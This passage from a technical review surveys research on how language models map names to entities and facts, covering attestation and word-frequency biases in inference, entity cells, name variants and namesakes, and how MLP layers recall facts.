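LLaMA's results do not fit the idea that names act as an index to memorised facts very well. Replacing the names with type labels removes every name that could lead to a memory, yet it lowered LLaMA's recall by only 1.5 points, compared with 14.7 points for frequent names. If the problem were the loss of the original names, both changes should have had a similar effect. Most of LLaMA's drop in recall with frequent names seems to come from the new names.

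Frequent names may reduce recall because they lead the model to retrieve knowledge that counts against the claim. A model trained on many texts about Helsinki may associate the city with other exports and label a claim about Granny Smith apples false. It would have less evidence against the claim about Sloterdijk. The model would still be looking up facts by name, but it would be finding evidence against the hypothesis rather than failing to find evidence for it. If so, familiarity with an entity does not in itself impair inference. An experimenter could test this by using frequent names in new but plausible claims, or by asking the model to label each altered hypothesis false or unknown.

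The swaps also cannot show that models look up facts by the name alone. Replacing "India" and "rice" changes the whole sentence, so a model that had memorised "India exports rice" word for word would also be unable to use that memory. Studies of neurons tied to single entities provide more direct evidence about names.

McKenna and colleagues repeated the swaps on RTE-1, an older inference dataset with longer and more varied sentences. The results were less consistent.

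| Recall on RTE-1 | Original | Type labels | Rare names | Frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 52.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.5 | 91.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 84.0 | 71.5 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

GPT-3.5 behaved much as before. LLaMA's recall rose with type labels and rare names, which McKenna and colleagues attribute to noise because the dataset is too hard for the model. PaLM lost at most 2 points with other real names but 12.5 points with type labels. Phrases like "location X" may be awkward input for PaLM, which could also explain part of its large loss with type labels on Levy/Holt. All three models had lower recall with frequent names than with rare ones on both datasets, although the difference for PaLM on RTE-1 was half a point.

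### When memory gives the wrong answer

A model that relies on attestation should do well when attestation gives the correct answer and badly when it does not. Such a model would get the step from "Google bought YouTube" to "Google owns YouTube" right, because the conclusion is both true and entailed. If the sentences are reversed, the model would get the step wrong, because the conclusion is still true but no longer follows. McKenna and colleagues divided the questions into these two groups and scored each model on the same scale, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.

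| Model and names | Levy/Holt, memory agrees | Levy/Holt, memory disagrees | RTE-1, memory agrees | RTE-1, memory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, original | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B, original | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaMA-65B, type labels | 52.1 | 34.4 | 59.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5, type labels | 67.1 | 18.8 | 80.1 | 56.4 |
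| PaLM-540B, type labels | 58.1 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 84.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance when memory conflicted with the correct answer. Replacing names with type labels improved all three models on these questions but made them worse on questions where memory had helped. This is stronger evidence that the models use memory than the fall in recall is, because a general shift away from answering "entail" would not by itself improve results on one group of questions and worsen them on the other.

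The researchers divided each model's questions according to that model's own judgments of what is true, so quirks in those judgments could have affected the result. As a check, they divided the questions again by a majority vote of the three models. The gap for GPT-3.5 shrank from 74.2 points to 47.3, while the gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly, to 58.8 and 52.4. The effect therefore does not depend on using each model's own judgments, though GPT-3.5's judgments may account for part of its original gap.

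PaLM's results on RTE-1 are an important exception. It scored 83.4 when memory conflicted with the answer, only 3.7 points less than when memory matched it. With type labels, it did better on the questions where memory conflicted with the answer. PaLM depended heavily on memory for short sentences about two entities, but hardly seemed to do so for longer sentences with more content. A large attestation effect on Levy/Holt therefore does not imply a large effect on inference in general.

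McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4, without worked examples. OpenAI did not provide the model's probabilities, so they compared its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the best score that random answers could achieve. They used the majority vote of the other three models to stand in for GPT-4's memory. GPT-4 beat the random baseline by 14.8 points when this vote agreed with the answer and by 5.6 when it disagreed. Because the vote is only a substitute for GPT-4's memory, the test shows a similar weakness without measuring it precisely.

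### A shortcut based on word frequency

Without names, a model can still use the frequency of the predicates as a shortcut. A specific statement often entails a more general one, and specific words tend to be rarer. Sprinting entails running, for instance, and "sprint" is rarer than "run". A model could therefore answer "entail" whenever the premise has the rarer predicate, without considering what either predicate means. McKenna and colleagues call this the relative frequency bias.

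They could not search the models' training text, so they estimated how common each predicate is from Google's counts of phrases in books. They then used random premises, so that nothing followed from the premise, and replaced names with type labels, so that the models could not use the names to recall memorised facts. When the premise had the rarer predicate rather than the more common one, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to affirm a false entailment, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely.

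Replacing names with type labels made the models depend less on memory but more on word frequency, which complicates its use as a remedy. On Levy/Holt, the average gap between questions that fit the frequency shortcut and questions that contradict it grew from 10.1 points with the original names to 16.1 with type labels.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that the datasets themselves favour this shortcut. In Levy/Holt, hypothesis predicates are about 2.4 times as frequent as premise predicates when the entailment is true, and rarer than premise predicates when there is no entailment. Two other widely used datasets have the same pattern, but the differences are much smaller. In RTE, a relative of RTE-1, the frequencies for true entailments differ by only about 2%.

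To explain the pattern, they used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to compare specific verbs such as "whisper" with general ones such as "talk". The general verbs were about three times as frequent on average. Word frequency is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two related verbs is more general, but not to whether the verbs are related.

### Attempts to correct the biases

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore the truth of the statements had little effect, so later researchers tried other remedies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) exploit attestation bias in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. Their method uses a language model to write versions of the premise with other entities, each of which the model recognises as true. The model then answers the inference question for each version, and the method combines the answers.

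Suppose the question is whether "Apple owns Samsung" entails "Apple bought Samsung". The method might replace the premise with "Google owns YouTube" and "Google owns Gmail". A model that answers from memory will answer yes to whether Google bought YouTube but no for Gmail, which Google built itself. The mixed answers correctly suggest that owning does not entail buying. If the entailment were real, the conclusion would be true for every true replacement premise, so answers from memory should all be yes. The method could still fail if the model produced only examples of companies that Google had bought, because no answer would then contradict the false rule.

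Liu and colleagues found that their method improved inference overall and reduced the effect of attestation bias. The method works around the bias without changing the model.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, changed the model instead of the question. An entailment graph links each predicate to those it entails, such as "buy" to "own". The researchers used these graphs to build training examples in which the inference is valid but the statements are counterfactual. Remembering facts about the entities does not help with these examples, so training on them should teach a model to rely on the predicates.

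Cheng, Li and colleagues tested the trained models with random premises, as McKenna and colleagues had done, and with randomly chosen names in place of the original ones. They report significantly fewer false affirmations due to attestation bias, and better inference with both the original and the random names. One would expect these results if the training had made the models less dependent on names.

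Cheng, Wang and Steedman's analysis qualifies this success. They trained four open models on entailment graphs and compared the models' scores on questions that fit the word-frequency shortcut and questions that contradict it. The scores measure how well a model separates true entailments from false ones.

| Model | Fits shortcut, before training | Fits shortcut, after | Contradicts shortcut, before training | Contradicts shortcut, after |
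|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came on questions that fit the shortcut. On the others, two models improved by less than two points and two got slightly worse. The predicates in the conclusions of the entailment graphs' true entailments are almost six times as frequent as those in the premises, which is an extreme form of the frequency pattern. The training may well have weakened the influence of names, but much of the overall gain in inference seems to come from relying more on word frequency.

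### Evidence from newer models

The work on entailment graphs also comes closest to repeating the name swaps on newer models. It covers Llama 3, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which are all open and mostly small. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat on the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

Researchers are still testing whether what a model remembers interferes with its reasoning. One task in SemEval-2026, a yearly competition between language-processing systems, is to judge whether a syllogism (a short argument with two premises and a conclusion) is valid. Some valid arguments have implausible content and some invalid ones have plausible content, so the task can measure the content effect, which is how much a model's accuracy depends on whether the argument is believable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026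 Task 11* (2026) explains that a larger content effect lowers a system's final score. However, the task measures the effect of whole statements being believable, not the influence of names in particular.

Names play a more direct role in a test from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For instance, a prompt might offer Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the choices and describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The answer has to be Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

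They ran 2,925 such questions on eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search. In the version that gives only the candidates' names, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The models often made these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Newer models can therefore still follow a strong association with a name when the prompt rules that answer out, although some configurations rarely do.

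Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often each association appears in training text. They support this with a mathematical model in which the more frequent association determines the answer. But that model assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. It therefore describes what would happen if a language model ignored the decisive fact, but does not explain why it would. Their test also requires knowledge about the two scientists, whereas McKenna and colleagues' questions can be answered without knowing anything about the entities.

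## From a name to an identity

The name swaps did not show how a model gets from a string of tokens to a particular person or place. Individual tokens often carry little information about the entity. Neither "Neil" nor "Young" alone identifies Neil Young, and the tokenizer for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, splits even the ordinary word "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine such pieces before it can look up any facts.

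### Merging the tokens of a name

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) examined the vector at the last token of a name, where the whole name is first available. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify a token or one of its neighbours from the vector at that token. If a probe can recover "Star" from the vector at "Wars", for instance, the vector still carries the earlier word.

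Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on the subjects of 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7B completes correctly. At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy in identifying both that token and the ones before it fell steeply in the early layers. Accuracy did not fall this way at earlier tokens in the subject, such as "Star" in "Star Wars". It did fall at the last tokens of long words in Wikipedia articles. They suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole. The results do not prove that the information is gone, since the model might keep it in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The tests also covered only two Llama models and entities that those models had memorised facts about.

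Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the merged word directly. They split words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as a single token, for example turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last piece with the model's starting vector for every token in its vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When a typing error had broken up the word, the closest match was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

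Words that always take several tokens have no single starting vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the right word 64% of the time. It did not recover 22.6% of the words from any layer, so it may have no merged representation of them.

The merging seems to happen in two stages. In the first two or three layers, attention heads carry information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Attention to those pieces then falls by as much as 90%, and the MLP layers add a representation of the whole word. To test whether recall depends on this merging, the researchers split country names in two and asked for each country's capital.

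| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name left whole | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Name split, MLP outputs carrying the country's name removed | 41% |

Removing MLP outputs anywhere does some damage, so the 41% is best compared with the 74%. The 33-point difference suggests that a model can fail to recall a capital because it has not combined the parts of the country's name, even though the whole name is in the prompt.

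### Entity cells

A merged vector could still represent only the string "Barack Obama". For the model to look up the man, other ways of writing his name have to lead to the same representation. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons that might connect these different names. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer that responds to a particular pattern in the residual stream by adding its own vector to the stream. They call a neuron that responds selectively to one entity an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

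They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, mainly countries, cities, famous people and well-known films. For each entity they wrote prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first standardised each activation: they subtracted the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation over the same prompts. The stability score $S$ of a neuron then compares its average standardised activation over the entity's prompts, $\bar{z}$, with the standard deviation over those prompts, $s$:

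$$S = \frac{\bar{z}^{2}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one neuron scores 9 and 11 on two prompts about Trump, and another scores 0 and 20. Both average 10, but their standard deviations are 1 and 10, so their stability scores are about 100 and 10. The neuron with the highest stability score in the model becomes the candidate entity cell. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the choice unstable because a neuron may score similarly on both by chance.

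They ran the search on seven models and got the clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The search covered all 28 of that model's layers, but 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Kaplan and colleagues saw Llama-2-7B merge words in roughly the same layers.

A neuron can respond to Obama's name without affecting the answer, so Yona and colleagues multiplied each candidate neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Applying a factor of −3 to the Obama neuron reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons had a similar entity-specific effect without disrupting the model in general. A negative factor reverses the neuron's output, which makes this a harsher test than switching the neuron off. A fall in recall therefore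 shows that the neuron can block access to facts about Obama, but not that the model needs the neuron to reach them.

In the second intervention, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set one entity cell to a value typical of its entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable. They report results for the 109 questions that the model answered correctly by this standard when the name was present.

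| Vector at the placeholder | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the matching cell | 63.3% |

One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this test, and adding more of the top-ranked neurons raised the total only to 42. However, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. They say this may make the result optimistic and that a test with one fixed strength should follow. The average vector also already marks X as some entity, so the neuron only had to select which one.

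Finally, they repeated the search with other forms of a name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. The short and long forms of "FBI" also shared a top neuron, as did the name of Paris in several scripts. Since the Chinese and Latin spellings of Paris have no tokens in common, the Paris neuron can hardly be responding to one fixed string.

In the published list of all 200 cells, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and the measurements come from the last token, so some of these neurons may respond to a final word or a group of related things instead of one entity. The final word does not always determine the top neuron, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons.

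The findings carried over well to the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, which had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. They carried over less well to the newer Qwen3-8B and poorly to other model families.

| Model | Cells that pass the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, entities recovered by injection | Same top neuron under other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
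| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures in the first two columns are 131 and 75. Among the few OLMo-7B cells that passed the first test, injection worked about as well as in Qwen, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also disturbed recall about the control entity. Other models may spread an entity's identity over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. There is therefore good evidence that entity cells are one way that one model reaches facts about famous entities, but much less evidence that they are a general mechanism.

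### Changing the name without changing the entity

If every form of a name led to the same identity, a model's answers would not depend on which form the question used. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with a dataset called RedirectQA. It relies on Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, so the researchers could pick out 33 types that are real variations of a name and sort them into three groups:

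- alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
- typical errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

The dataset covers 14,672 facts and 15,888 redirect names. In each comparison, the model gets the same question twice, once with the title of the Wikipedia article and once with a redirect, so the correct answer stays the same. For example, Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor under his pseudonym, Jack Back. Its answer for Stan Coveleski changed from baseball player to actor when the question misspelled his surname as "Covaleski". Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" made no difference.

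In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 comparisons. That figure understates the problem because pairs with two wrong answers, 47% of the total, count as consistent. The published counts imply that the model answered 7,106 questions correctly under the article title but got about 40% of those wrong under the redirect. Of the questions it got wrong under the title, it got about 8% right under the redirect.

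Nishida and colleagues' main study covered 13 models, and they report the changes by model and type of name, not as one overall rate. All the models changed some of their answers, including GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, though not always. Spelling variants changed the fewest answers, alternative names and abbreviations changed the most, and typical errors generally fell between them. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of a name were easier, possibly because they often contain the familiar one. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

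Alternative names may be difficult partly because some are ambiguous. The researchers removed any redirect that matches the main label of another Wikidata entity, but they kept nearly 1,000 surnames and about 400 given names. Many people can share a surname even if no entity has it as a label, so a wrong answer may be about someone else with that surname.

A model may also recall a fact under another name but not under the article title. Pythia-12B answered baseball when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered soccer when asked about Pepillo II, another name for the same man. A test that used only the title would have suggested that the model had not learned this fact.

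### Is it the name or the entity that has to be familiar?

A model might store a separate set of facts under each name. If so, its accuracy for "Jack Back" should depend on how often the training text uses that name, and the many mentions of "David Guetta" should not help. Nishida and colleagues examined this in ten models whose training text is public. They used a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, and counted how often each entity appears under any name and how often under the name in the question.

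The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count tracks accuracy after controlling for the other. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Article title: entity count | Article title: name count | Redirect: entity count | Redirect: name count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
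| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Once the entity's count is known, the name's own count adds almost nothing for article titles, though both counts usually matter for redirects. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help a model answer questions that use another, which would not happen if each name had a separate memory. The result held when the researchers excluded redirect names that appear ten times or fewer.

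The correlations are all small, and they depend on the linking program. If the program misses many mentions of a rare name, the entity's total could predict accuracy simply because it is a better estimate of how often the name appeared in the training data. For redirects in OLMo-2-32B, the name's own count matters more than the entity's, so a single rule may not cover every case.

Models do not always recognise aliases when asked about them. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions, such as whether NYT is an initialism for *The New York Times*. It accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so it may simply be bad at yes-or-no questions. Even so, its scores on these questions did not explain why some types of name changed its answers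 more than others.

### Why the same cell can go with different answers

RedirectQA and the finding that many spellings activate one entity cell appear to conflict partly because the two studies looked at different cases. The evidence on spellings in Qwen2.5-7B concerns a few very famous entities, while RedirectQA covers thousands of entities of widely varying fame and does not include that model. The results roughly agree where the studies are most similar. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both, had the same top neuron for only half of the alternative forms that Yona and colleagues tried. Minor misspellings of "Barack Obama" also resemble the spelling variants in RedirectQA, which changed the fewest answers.

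Models have more trouble connecting an entity's names when they look very different. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how closely a model's vectors for mentions of the same entity cluster and how well they separate from those of other entities. In Llama-2-7B, the overall score for entities with several names rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, where 1 is perfect. All five models tested did notably worse when an entity's names had few letters in common. Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. These mentions came from full sentences, so nearby words such as "basketball" may have helped the model group them, whereas a short question about Taugrés gives it much less context.

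The model may treat two spellings differently even when they share a top neuron. The stability score ranks neurons within a model, so the same neuron can come first for both spellings but respond more weakly to one. Strength appears to matter, since Yona and colleagues had to adjust it for each entity. The matching cell also failed to restore more than a third of the known answers, which suggests that recall needs other information from the name or that the later step of extracting an attribute can fail separately.

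No one appears to have tested these explanations directly. An experimenter could measure the entity cell's activation under both names in RedirectQA, and compare the pairs of names where the answer changes with those where it does not. If the cell is weakly active or inactive whenever the model answers wrongly, the model is failing to get from the name to the identity. If the cell is equally active under both names, the failure comes after that step.

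### One name for several entities

A lookup can also go wrong when a name fits more than one entity, because the model has to use the rest of the text to choose between them. Sakata and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at layer 0, where they depend only on the token itself, but are clearly separated by layer 8. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and used the name's second mention, so that its vector could reflect the whole sentence. In an ordinary question that begins with the name, the words that show which entity is meant may come too late to affect the name's vector, though later positions can still use them.

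Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested how models choose between the meanings of a name, using 49 company names that also refer to something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. They first checked that all six models could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year, and recorded whether the model used the right meaning, regardless of whether its answer was true.

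| | Meaning the models prefer | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Property only ("founding year of Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Property and type ("founding year of company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

The models usually interpreted a name as its more popular meaning on Wikipedia. Asked for the gender of Amazon, Mixtral replied that Amazon.com is a company and has no gender. Without a hint about the type, none of the models took "Boeing" to mean the founder, William Boeing, when asked for Boeing's date of birth. His Wikipedia page has fewer readers than the company's. They did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular than the company. Some of these "errors" are reasonable responses, since few people would ask for William Boeing's birthday by surname alone. The lower score for the less popular meaning when the question states the type is harder to excuse.

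These models date from 2024 or earlier. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) provide some newer evidence in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They built a database of 1.6 million entities by asking GPT-5.1 for facts about one entity, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. In the database, 131,990 entities share 41,275 names. Munich, for instance, is the name of both a city and a 2005 film. A prompt that contains only the name doesn't specify which one to describe, so the researchers added a short description to each request. They used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether each new mention matched an entity already in the database.

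With this help, confusion between namesakes was rare. In a manual check of 100 mentions that GPT-5-mini had matched to an entity of the same name, 98 were correct. Matching different names for the same entity was harder, and 9 of 100 aliases were attached to the wrong entity. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski claim that language models have no built-in representation of entities, only of strings. But their experiments examine only the models' output, and evidence from inside models, reported by Sakata and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues, suggests that the claim is too strong.

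Shared names can also make a model look worse than it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that the most common flaw in its own test questions was a name that fits several entities. One question about "Norwich" referred to the town in Vermont, not the much better-known city in England. A model that answers about the English city is marked wrong because the question is ambiguous.

### Two people in one biography

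A model that does not distinguish between people who share a name can combine true facts about each of them into a false account of one person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and asked five models to write a biography for each name. They included five Wikipedia passages with every request, and these passages often covered more than one of the people.

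Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the date of death to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. A biography of John Hemming began with the historian and explorer, then gave him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the Oxford physics degree of a third.

Checking each statement separately misses such errors. FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy, splits a text into short claims and counts how many of them Wikipedia supports. Both biographies scored 100%, because every claim is true of someone called Dick Hanley or John Hemming. Chiang and Lee's version first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against a single person's page. The Hemming biography scored 71% on this version. For two of the open models, Llama and Tulu,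 human checkers using the new measure gave scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore did. ChatGPT kept people with the same name apart much better than the four open models.

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, found the same kind of merging when models were given documents about several people with the same name and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" In both studies the facts came from supplied text, so they do not establish how often models merge namesakes from memory. A model might do so if the vector at the end of "Dick Hanley" leaves open which man is meant and the model then recalls one man's birth date and the other's date of death. The risk may be greatest when neither namesake is famous, because the name would then have no dominant meaning to make the model recall every fact about the same person.

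## From an identity to one of its facts

A model may have stored the Colosseum's city, country and age, but only the country correctly completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". After identifying the entity, the model still has to find the right attribute.

### The MLP layer as a set of keys and values

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has one list of weights for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the first list as a key and the second as a value. The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key and adds up the values, weighting each one by how well its key matches:

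$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ and the key $k_i$ point in similar directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron whose key does not match adds nothing. The vector $b$ is the same for every input. If $x$ matches the first key with strength 2, the second with strength 0.5 and no others, the output is $2v_1 + 0.5v_2 + b$. Some models use another function instead of ReLU, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula for the general case. In these terms, an entity cell is a neuron whose key matches one entity.

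To see what keys respond to, Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 at random from a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that matched each key best. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one pattern for every key. One key matched passages ending in "substitutes", and another matched passages about television shows. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to wording, and those in upper layers to topics.

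These keys look more like detectors for kinds of text than labels for entities, and few of the values contain a ready-made answer. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring word was the actual next word in its key's best-matching passage for at most about 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the top-scoring word for the whole layer was not the top-scoring word for any of its neurons. The formula therefore shows how an MLP layer could store facts, but it gives no reason to expect one neuron per fact.

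### Tracing a fact through the model

To find where a model recalls a particular fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should produce "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the vector at every position and layer.
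2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one of the clean vectors.

The indirect effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give a similar prompt about the Space Needle, where noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised that probability to 0.401, the vector's indirect effect would be 0.4.

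Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers stopped helping when the researchers held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The early vectors therefore seem to matter because of their effect on later MLP layers.

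From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model receive a vector representing the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits a single MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's whole pattern of neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" as the key, then changes the layer's output weights so that this key produces a new value, such as one that makes the model answer "Paris".

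On a set of 10,000 statements, ROME raised the share of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%. Meng and colleagues also report that the edits carried over to other wordings and mostly did not affect other subjects. If the model looks up facts by subject, we would expect an edit to carry over to different sentences about the same subject.

### Three steps to an answer

Geva and colleagues (2023) examined how information about the answer reaches the end of the prompt. They divide the process into subject enrichment, transfer to the last position, and extraction of the attribute.

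In the early and middle layers, the vector at the subject's last token comes to represent many things associated with the subject, a process called subject enrichment. To read this vector, Geva and colleagues applied the calculation that normally turns the final layer's output into word probabilities. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the highest-ranked words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The researchers also measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50%, whereas it was 4.1% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2.

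Switching off the early MLP layers at this position, ten at a time, lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. The MLP layers therefore supply most of the associated words, but not every associated word corresponds to a fact about the subject. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". When the name comes before the relation, the model also has to build this vector before it has any information about which fact it will need.

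Geva and colleagues then tested how information reaches the last position by blocking it from reading other tokens. Blocking the tokens outside the subject's name, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers, so information about the relation arrives first. This order held whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first. Some information may already have moved through other positions before the block, so the percentages don't measure the full contribution of each part of the prompt.

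Attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute from the enriched vector and add it at the last position. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer's output there ranked the eventual answer first. In the subject's own vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word. When the researchers gave the attention layers a version of the subject's vector from before enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

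In the last step, attention heads may also supply some facts themselves, as well as moving facts stored in MLP layers. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked part of the subject's name to the answer, so some attributes may enter during extraction instead of enrichment. The 68.2% figure also means that nearly a third of correct answers showed no visible extraction by attention. Some of those may be the shortcut answers that Saynova and colleagues identified.

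### Adding up the contributions

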